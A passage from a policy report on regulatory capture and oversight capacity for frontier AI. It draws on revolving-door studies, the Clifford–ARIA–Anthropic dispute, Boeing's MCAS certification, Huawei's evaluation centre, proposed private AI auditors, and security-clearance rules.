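A subtler form, often called cultural capture, involves no reward. Overseers spend their days with people from the industry and gradually adopt the industry's view of what counts as a problem. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes how this might happen at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC's lawyers constantly meet the lawyers who defend companies, many of whom used to work at the SEC, but rarely meet those who sue companies on behalf of investors. They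 may therefore absorb the defence lawyers' hostility to investors' lawsuits.

An AI tester who trained at a company may accept a test limit of 10 million tokens because everybody there used it, without asking whether a real attacker would stop at that point. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns of this kind of group-think about risks, because the people qualified to work for a regulator often have the same training and contacts as those in the industry.

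In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned advocacy, but only seven mentioned cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people with prestige. These counts don't measure how much influence each channel has. Cultural capture may also be harder to notice than lobbying, especially for people who work in the same circles.

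Companies can capture an overseer even if nobody changes jobs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports a concern that AI safety institutes need close relations with companies to get access to their models, and that this reduces the appetite for tougher enforcement. A ban on hiring from industry would not remove that dependence.

### What studies of the revolving door have found

Economists have two main theories about how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators. It may make them lenient, because they want to please a future employer, or tougher, because strict and skilful work shows how well they know the rules, and companies hire for that knowledge.

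deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, a paper published in its final form in 2015, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive. They didn't use the SEC's success in court, because 93% of the cases ended in settlements.

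The lawyers who left for private firms had won higher damages on average, in cases that included damages, and were no softer on the other two measures. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher still. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a typical number of SEC defence cases, those who joined a firm in the top quarter had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms did about as well as their colleagues.

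The study found some signs of favours. A few outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked near senior officials in Washington or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also couldn't cover investigations that the SEC dropped before filing a case, where a favour would be easiest to hide. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group didn't dispute the findings, but that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

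A larger study of banking found similar results. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 35,000 online CVs of current and former US bank regulators. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was strict. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left for banks at those times. The pattern fits the theory that strict and complicated rules make regulators' knowledge more valuable. But the CVs don't show how each regulator treated a future employer, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out favours in individual cases.

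The figures on retention may be more useful to AI overseers. About 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was booming. A body that oversees AI during an investment boom should expect to lose staff faster, especially its better-educated staff.

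In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives' careers from 2001 to 2015. They found that a financial firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6%, compared with its industry, on the day it announced hiring a former regulator. Investors might expect either better management or easier treatment. In the next quarter, however, firm-specific swings in the share price fell by about 7.5% of their average, and the firm borrowed less. Neither change appeared when a firm hired someone from an agency that didn't regulate it.

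Shive and Forster think firms often hire former regulators for their expertise, perhaps because their regulator wants them to reduce their risks. In that case, the hire may be part of a clean-up that would have happened anyway. They also found little sign of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after a hire, although they could check only public actions.

The clearest evidence of favours comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners often leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. The office distributes applications almost at random within each specialist group, so examiners can't easily pick the best ones from a favourite firm. The study compared how the same examiner treated different firms.

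Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same postal area, which suggests that they wanted to please several possible employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

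The researchers tried to rule out other explanations, such as examiners joining firms whose work they already admire. They found that examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

### Why the results differ

These findings can all be true, because a regulator could be strict with nearly every company and still be lenient with one. deHaan and colleagues measured how tough lawyers were across their cases, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured whether an examiner treated a future employer better than other firms.

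The work also differs in how visible it is. A big SEC case is public, and opposing lawyers see who handled it well, so a tough decision in court can help a career. A patent examiner makes a long series of small decisions, and busy supervisors approve most of them with little checking. Few people notice these decisions, so hardly anyone will admire an examiner for rejecting one more application.

Testing frontier models partly resembles both jobs. As in the patent office, many results stay confidential, and a tester's next employer may well be a company whose model they are testing now, because only a few companies build these models. But a researcher who finds a serious flaw and publishes it can become well known in the field, which rewards toughness. This suggests that an overseer should publish test results under the testers' names whenever it can do so safely, though nobody has yet run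 a comparable study of AI testers.

Senior US federal staff whose salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) are banned for one year from contacting their former agency on behalf of a new employer. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll records for 22 million employees across the federal government from 2004 to 2021, and found unusually many paid just below the threshold in 33 agencies. In those agencies, an estimated 49% of staff were willing to give up pay, $6,400 on average, to stay below it.

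The SEC was exempt from this rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only from 2014. SEC lawyers above the threshold then brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that the prospect of outside jobs had been holding them back. This finding and that of deHaan and colleagues, who studied the same agency, could both be right, although they seem to conflict. DeHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pursued cases after the SEC had filed them, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement took place. Some lawyers may have brought fewer cases but fought them hard.

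### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for Horizon fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from existing harms such as biased algorithms. They also feared that the fellows would support licensing rules that would protect the leading AI companies.

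Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. POGO's Tim Stretton argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest.

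Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that they were steering policy. Horizon says that it is independent and nonpartisan, that its funders don't choose the fellows or their placements, and that the host office directs a fellow's work.

Those arrangements make direct instructions less likely, but they don't fully resolve the critics' concerns. A programme can influence policy through its choice of applicants, even if it never tells them what to think. If it mostly selects people who already worry about catastrophic risk, the offices they join will hear more about it. But Stretton's rule would exclude most AI fellows from AI policy, because few funders pay for specialists in a subject they don't care about. The House of Representatives' ethics rules take a middle course by requiring that a fellow's duties not benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. That restriction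 works better when the sponsor is a company seeking a contract than when it is a philanthropist seeking legislation.

The same problem arises when companies provide the money. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped fund a group of AI fellows that AAAS had placed in the Senate. If Congress wants to avoid both sources of money, it will have to pay for the specialists itself.

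### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Britain had a similar dispute in 2026 about a more senior person. Matt Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser, written the government's AI action plan and helped build the taskforce that became AISI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, and that he would keep the ARIA post.

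ARIA doesn't oversee AI companies, but it funds AI research and pays Anthropic for a commercial licence. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to the AI minister. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information, and whether it considered any conflict too serious to manage through recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned). openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* put the concern about information more bluntly, saying that Clifford could see confidential details of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

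Anthropic answered that Clifford would stay out of any business involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided what to buy and which projects to fund (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). ARIA said its sponsoring department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody had accused him of anything improper.

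After the resignation, it was still unclear how officials had come to approve the arrangement, and Liam Byrne raised the question in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked the government to publish its assessment and say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies.

McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Clifford would stay at ARIA until 6 November under further terms. He had to keep out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards.

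McDonald promised a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest, but he didn't answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. The September terms suggest that it is not enough when a chair would have to stay out of too many decisions. Anthropic could gain from a decision that never mentioned it, such as a grant to a competitor or a change of research priorities, and a chair who stays out of all such decisions can do little of the job at an agency with a large interest in AI.

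### Which safeguards work?

Recusal suits a small conflict in a large organisation, where an official who owns shares in one of 500 regulated companies can leave that company's file to a colleague. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and a strict finding against one may help the others, so a former OpenAI employee who avoids only OpenAI's models still has a conflict when testing Anthropic's. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that US law also requires federal officials to recuse themselves during job negotiations. But a rule that starts with negotiations would not cover the patent examiners' favouritism towards firms that might hire them one day, including some that never did.

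Divestment, meaning the sale of shares that create a conflict, removes an existing financial interest but not a secondee's interest in their future salary. It can also be very expensive for the official. After Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares, the company's value headed towards 225 times its earlier level, although new share issues would have reduced the gain on each share. Few specialists would give up such a gain for a two-year posting, and an employee of an unlisted company may need its permission to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many frontier AI experts hold shares in these companies, so a strict ban on holding them would exclude much of a small pool.

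Cooling-off periods limit what former officials can do for a new employer. American law mainly restricts attempts to influence former colleagues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*. This leaves a large gap for behind-the-scenes work. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, could not appear before the agency for a year but could still advise his new firm's clients, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

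The British rules have the same weakness. Liam Booth-Smith, a former senior official in the prime minister's office, took an external affairs role at Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic* notes that former senior officials may not lobby the government for two years. It also warns that he might seem to offer the company unfair access and influence. Other Anthropic staff could still lobby using his knowledge.

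Salary thresholds make cooling-off rules easier to avoid. According to PoliSciData, congressional staff moved into jobs that paid less than the threshold in their rule, and those who did were more likely to become lobbyists. The federal threshold counts basic pay but not the local supplements that most civil servants receive, so the one-year ban probably doesn't cover most of CAISSI's technical staff.

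A longer ban might achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the effects of three changes with a model based on their payroll data:

| Change | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the ban from one year to two | Falls 0.5% | Falls 0.13% |
| Abolish the ban | Rises 1.7% | Rises 0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient regulators | Falls 50% | Falls 4.1% |

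The model suggests that checking officials' decisions reduces leniency by about 12% for each 1% of potential recruits lost, compared with about 4% for the longer ban, which restricts their next job. These are estimates for the whole federal government, and an AI overseer competes for much scarcer people. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) finds the evidence on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the risk from senior appointments. Leaders choose which cases and tests to pursue, and these choices are harder to check than a single result.

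Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts, disclosure of financial and advisory ties, and cooling-off periods. A register can't stop a conflict by itself, but it lets outsiders object. In Clifford's case, officials had known about the job for a month and approved the arrangement in private. He gave up the ARIA post four days after the public found out.

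An AI overseer could check decisions by having a second tester rerun a random sample of evaluations without knowing the first tester's conclusions. The second tester should come from a different employer, since two people from the same company may share the same blind spots. The overseer could also require a written reason whenever a manager drops a planned test or softens a finding. These checks would take staff time, a real burden for a safety unit of 40 people, but they would catch honest mistakes as well as favours.

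## What happens when overseers depend on other people's engineers?

An oversight body that can't hire or borrow enough specialists can rely on engineers who work for somebody else. Aviation regulators let manufacturers' own staff carry out official checks, and Britain had Huawei employees search Huawei's equipment for security flaws. Nuclear and bank regulators station their own staff at company sites, but those staff depend on company employees for much of what they learn. American lawmakers have proposed private auditors for AI.

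| Arrangement | Who employs the expert | Who directs the work | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegated unit | Boeing | Boeing, under federal supervision | A federal office of 45 people |
| Huawei's evaluation centre | Huawei | The centre's managers, with a yearly programme that British intelligence approves | British intelligence and outside auditors |
| Resident inspectors and on-site bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator's managers |
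| Licensed AI auditors (proposed) | A private company that the developer retains | The private company, under federal rules | The US AI testing centre |

### Boeing engineers acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before American airlines can carry passengers in it. One design produces more documents than the agency's engineers could read, so the law lets the agency delegate some of the work. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people did this work. Its engineers examined the company's designs and test results and decided on the FAA's behalf whether they met the rules. An FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers, supervised the unit and did the certification work that the agency had not delegated.

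In 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of a plane that dates from 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different place, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

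After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the plane's flight controls. None of the FAA members had worked on the original certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) accepted delegation in principle, since most aviation authorities use it. But it found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so couldn't judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

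The FAA lost track of MCAS gradually. Boeing had designed it for tight turns at high speed, but during flight tests extended it to low speeds to improve the plane's behaviour near a stall. Boeing revised the software requirements without updating the safety assessment, and some of the papers it had sent the FAA still described the old version. It described MCAS across several documents, many of them updates of papers for the earlier 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. Boeing's engineers didn't think of MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker.

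The FAA also delegated the review of documents that might have alerted it. At first it let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and it added others later. It originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated those too. An overseer has to know which parts of a design are dangerous before it can choose which checks to delegate, and the FAA didn't know. The reviewers believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can prove this, but standard guidance on fail-safe design covers the kind of weaknesses they found, such as MCAS's failure to compare the two sensors.

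Staff numbers partly explain the failure. The FAA office had about one engineer for every 60 people in Boeing's unit, and two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of whom were new to the work. Delegation is meant to reduce the number of staff the agency needs, so the low ratio doesn't prove neglect, but two people can't follow every change to an airliner over five years. The agency also had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, although Boeing was counting on pilots to recognise and correct an MCAS fault within seconds.

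Boeing's engineers could have told the FAA more, but the company's procedures discouraged it. Engineers with a concern had to try to settle it inside the unit first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand an accepted method of showing compliance, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on these engineers.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff and published in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation, was harsher. The staff blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. According to Business Jet Traveler, they found that Boeing's authorised representatives had sometimes kept safety concerns from the FAA. In 2016 one representative raised the danger within Boeing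 of repeated MCAS activation, but did not tell the agency.

Capture is harder to establish than a shortage of staff, because an office with too few engineers to understand a design will defer to the manufacturer even if it has no wish to please the company. The distinction matters because more engineers would help an office that lacks knowledge, but a captured office might not let them do their job. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve individual members of units like Boeing's, and banned companies from interfering with those members' work.

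### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

British phone and internet companies bought much of their equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried that the equipment might leave national networks open to attack. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. The staff looked for flaws in Huawei's products under the direction of GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for protecting communications, and later of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

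In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether the Huawei employees at the company's cyber security evaluation centre could be independent of Huawei, and recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff instead. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, reviewed the centre and disagreed. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), which summarises the review, argues that only Huawei's employees could be sure of full access to its equipment, code and designers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would hinder outsiders, and taxpayers might become liable for commercial losses.

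The government also tightened its control over the centre. GCHQ could already veto appointments through vetting, and it now took charge of choosing senior staff. An oversight board started work in 2014, with a senior GCHQ official as chair, a Huawei executive as deputy, and members from government and the telecoms companies. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year GCHQ or the NCSC assessed the technical ability of the centre's staff. The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered through budgets, hiring or the late delivery of equipment.

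At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services. They completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 in 2017, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the telecoms companies.

But finding flaws in a product's code is of limited use if the product runs different code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. To check that the two matched, the centre had to convert Huawei's source code itself and get a file equivalent to the one in British networks. It couldn't do this reliably, because Huawei had at first sent only part of the source code and Huawei's conversion process gave inconsistent results. The centre might therefore examine a different version from the one the network ran.

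This was the main reason the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* gave only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control. The board was also worried about security-critical software from outside suppliers. Support for some of it would end in 2020, often before Huawei planned to retire the products that contained it.

Huawei sent the missing code three months early, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) records no material progress on the remaining problems. The board again gave only limited assurance. Some serious flaws from earlier evaluations were still present in newer versions. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan for the money. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

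The board praised the centre's staff as "world-class". Although Huawei paid them, they had supplied the evidence for a public judgement that embarrassed the company, something Boeing's engineers never did to Boeing. The NCSC approved the centre's yearly programme, so Huawei couldn't steer the staff away from its weakest products. The staff's results went directly to the telecoms companies, and the NCSC's own specialists could judge the quality of the work. Huawei also had a commercial reason to tolerate bad news, because it would probably have lost British customers without the centre.

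But the centre could not make anyone act on its findings. One telecoms company put a text-message system into service despite problems with its evaluation, and by the time of the 2018 report it had still not moved to a version the centre could evaluate. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes a more serious flaw from 2019, which engineers fixed before anyone could exploit it. In July 2020 the government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from important chip suppliers, and the NCSC doubted it could manage the risks of the replacements.

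The model that a company submits for testing may differ from the one it sells. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost every week. An evaluator therefore needs proof of which version it tested and a rule for when an update requires a new test.

### Regulators who work on site

A resident inspector works for the overseer but has a desk at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It has normally posted at least two to each site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access to the plant as its regular employees, and forbid those employees to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

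Resident inspectors see a plant on ordinary working days as well as on days the company has prepared for. But years of dealing with the same managers expose them to cultural capture, so the commission limits a posting to seven years, even though each rotation removes an inspector who knows the plant well.

Being on site doesn't help inspectors who can't interpret what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. Resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and in clogged air filters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the inspectors hadn't recognised these deposits as signs of serious trouble and hadn't fully reported them to colleagues.

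Banking regulators had a different problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed so many dangers. Beim interviewed staff for an internal review and found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners were also afraid to contradict their own bosses, who often weakened their findings to reach a consensus.

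A seven-year limit won't prevent capture if it can set in within three weeks. Rotation brings in newcomers who may notice what their predecessors no longer saw, but managers still decide what happens to an unwelcome finding. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and dismissed her after seven months. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman Sachs had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a judge threw out her lawsuit before trial.

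### Private auditors and evaluators for AI companies

The most detailed US plan for private AI auditors is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body that audits how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The director of CAISI (now CAISSI) would license and oversee these auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

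Federal rules for auditors may matter more than the audits. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the federal draft with an Illinois law under which AI companies hire and pay their own auditors. The Illinois law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Under the federal draft, CAISI would write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, set minimum requirements for audits, and decide when an auditor should lose its licence.

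The draft is weaker on what happens after an audit. CAISI could penalise a developer that failed to retain an auditor or withheld records, but Bullock doubts it could penalise one that ignored the auditor's advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reads the draft the same way. A developer could pay for an honest audit, learn that its safeguards were inadequate and release the model anyway. The draft stalled, largely because it would have overridden state AI laws, but the idea of independent audits has survived. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title.

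Anthropic's June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Assigning evaluators addresses Bullock's worry more directly than a licence does, because evaluators gain little by pleasing a company that can't choose them.

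A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October was looser than the Great American AI Act. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A licence lets the government remove a careless evaluator before a disaster, though a slow licensing office might keep out some of the few organisations that can do this work. Without licences, the dispute may reach a judge first, and the government would need experts good enough to contradict the evaluator in court.

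In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators inside the labs, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). An evaluator inside a lab could learn about tests the company dropped, or about warning signs during training that aren't visible in the finished model.

The older cases suggest that evaluators should be able to reach the regulator without going through the lab's managers, which Boeing's engineers could not do. They also suggest that evaluators need enough skill to recognise warning signs in AI comparable to acid in an air filter, and superiors who will back an unwelcome finding. That backing depends more on the regulator than on the lab.

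### Can private evaluators replace government specialists?

Private bodies can hire people whom governments can't afford. METR, for example, pays its senior technical staff more than AISI can, and needs no exemption from civil service rules to appoint them. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes that the government instead authorise several private bodies, which could compete with different methods. Developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

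Competition could improve testing methods, but it also lets developers look for the most lenient auditor. Ball's scheme would protect developers from lawsuits, removing one of the few penalties for choosing a bad one. It includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but government officials must still decide which auditors to authorise and notice when one lowers its standards. Officials who can only read an auditor's report are in much the same position as the FAA's engineers were with Boeing's paperwork.

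It is also doubtful that private assessors would be faster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy framework, points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government agency might assess them more quickly itself. If a model needs official approval before release, the agency's capacity will limit the speed whoever does the assessments.

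The small number of labs would also make it easier to check private auditors. Suppose five developers each have two audits a year, and auditors do two of the ten badly. An agency that repeats three of the ten at random has a 53% chance of picking at least one bad one, and a 78% chance if it repeats five. The agency would need access to the models, enough computing power and staff who can rerun the tests, but far fewer staff than if it did every audit itself.

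Bullock argues that the government can't build such expertise in days or even months, so it should start before an emergency. A market for private auditors could make this harder by creating more employers for the same specialists. The American centre's general pay ceiling is already slightly below METR's minimum pay for senior technical staff, so the centre could struggle to hire anyone as skilled as the auditors it would license.

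## How do security clearances affect who can oversee?

Even skilled government evaluators and private auditors can judge only the evidence that officials let them see. Some tests of frontier models draw on secrets about weapons or hacking, which people normally need a security clearance to read. Clearance rules exclude some specialists because of their nationality or where they have lived, even if nobody doubts their honesty.

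### Clearance levels and waiting times

Every British civil servant goes through a basic check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. The British government's *National security vetting* describes three main levels above this. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) adds spent convictions, a security questionnaire and a search of MI5's records. The Security Check (SC) adds credit history, and its holders can work regularly with SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who often handle TOP SECRET material without supervision. Investigators examine DV applicants' finances in detail and interview the applicants and their referees.

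Vetting depends on records, and officials can find few British records about someone who has just arrived. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV usually requires at least ten. These aren't absolute limits. The Welsh Parliament asks applicants about three years' residence, but its *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) says a shorter stay doesn't necessarily rule someone out if the checks still produce enough information.

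American officials classify information by the harm its disclosure could do. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* defines Secret information as information that would cause "serious damage" to national security if disclosed, and Top Secret information as information that would cause "exceptionally grave damage". Some intelligence is also sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which agencies divide into compartments. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to see what is in a compartment.

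| Level | Normal access | Usual requirement | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: CTC | Material useful to terrorists, some sensitive sites | 2 years' UK residence | Target: 85% within 25 days (2023) |
| UK: SC | Regular SECRET, occasional supervised TOP SECRET | 2 years' UK residence | Target: 85% within 25 days (2023) |
| UK: DV | Regular TOP SECRET | 10 years' UK residence | Target: 85% within 95 days (2023) |
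| US: Secret | Secret | US citizenship | Average: 85 days (January to March 2026) |
| US: Top Secret | Top Secret | US citizenship | Average: 148 days (January to March 2026) |
| US: SCI | Approved compartments | US citizenship | No separate figure |

The British figures are targets from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), and the vetting agency was then missing them badly. In April 2022 it finished only 7% of DV cases within 95 days. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) that the agency had recovered and was meeting all its targets. But when asked for the latest average times, he gave none in *Vetting* (2025), and in *Defence* (2026) he argued that detailed figures could prejudice national security. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, publishes its median times for each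 level (184 days for the highest in November 2026), which makes his argument harder to accept.

The American averages come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The council, which oversees federal vetting, wants to cut them to 40 days for Secret-level cases and 75 for Top Secret. Private contractors' staff may wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that the average for defence contractors' staff in the summer of 2026 was 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret, including the slowest cases. A private AI auditor's employees would probably join the same queue.

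The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has warned that the data on clearance times are not reliable enough for the intelligence director's office to oversee the system. Jones reports in *DCSA Processing Times* that GAO checked 42 statistics from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, though the sample was not representative and agencies have since corrected the calculation. Top Secret cases averaged 220 days in the third quarter of 2025, down by about a third in six months but still longer than the roughly four months between generations of frontier models.

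### Need to know

A clearance shows that the government trusts somebody with secrets at a certain level. To see a particular document or briefing at that level, they must also show a "need to know", meaning that their work requires it. An AISI biologist with DV, for example, would have no automatic right to read about a hacking operation.

This rule limits the damage one disloyal person can do, but it also gives power to whoever decides what an overseer needs. For Congress, that is often the agency being overseen. Under Senate rules quoted in POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020), the executive department that holds the information decides. The agency that wrote the tasks in a classified AI test could therefore refuse to show them to a Senate aide, even one with the right clearance.

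In 2006, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility began investigating whether colleagues had acted properly when they approved the National Security Agency's surveillance without warrants. President George W. Bush refused the lawyers clearance for the programme, so they had to close the inquiry. They reopened it in late 2007, after a new attorney general took office and they received the clearances. The office had kept its budget, but without clearances it could not work on the case for more than a year.

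### Members of Congress and their staff

Members of Congress have access to secrets by virtue of their office, without needing a clearance, but their staff must have one. POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* argues that this weakens oversight, because members rely on staff to read and explain large amounts of material, and those staff often lack the right clearance.

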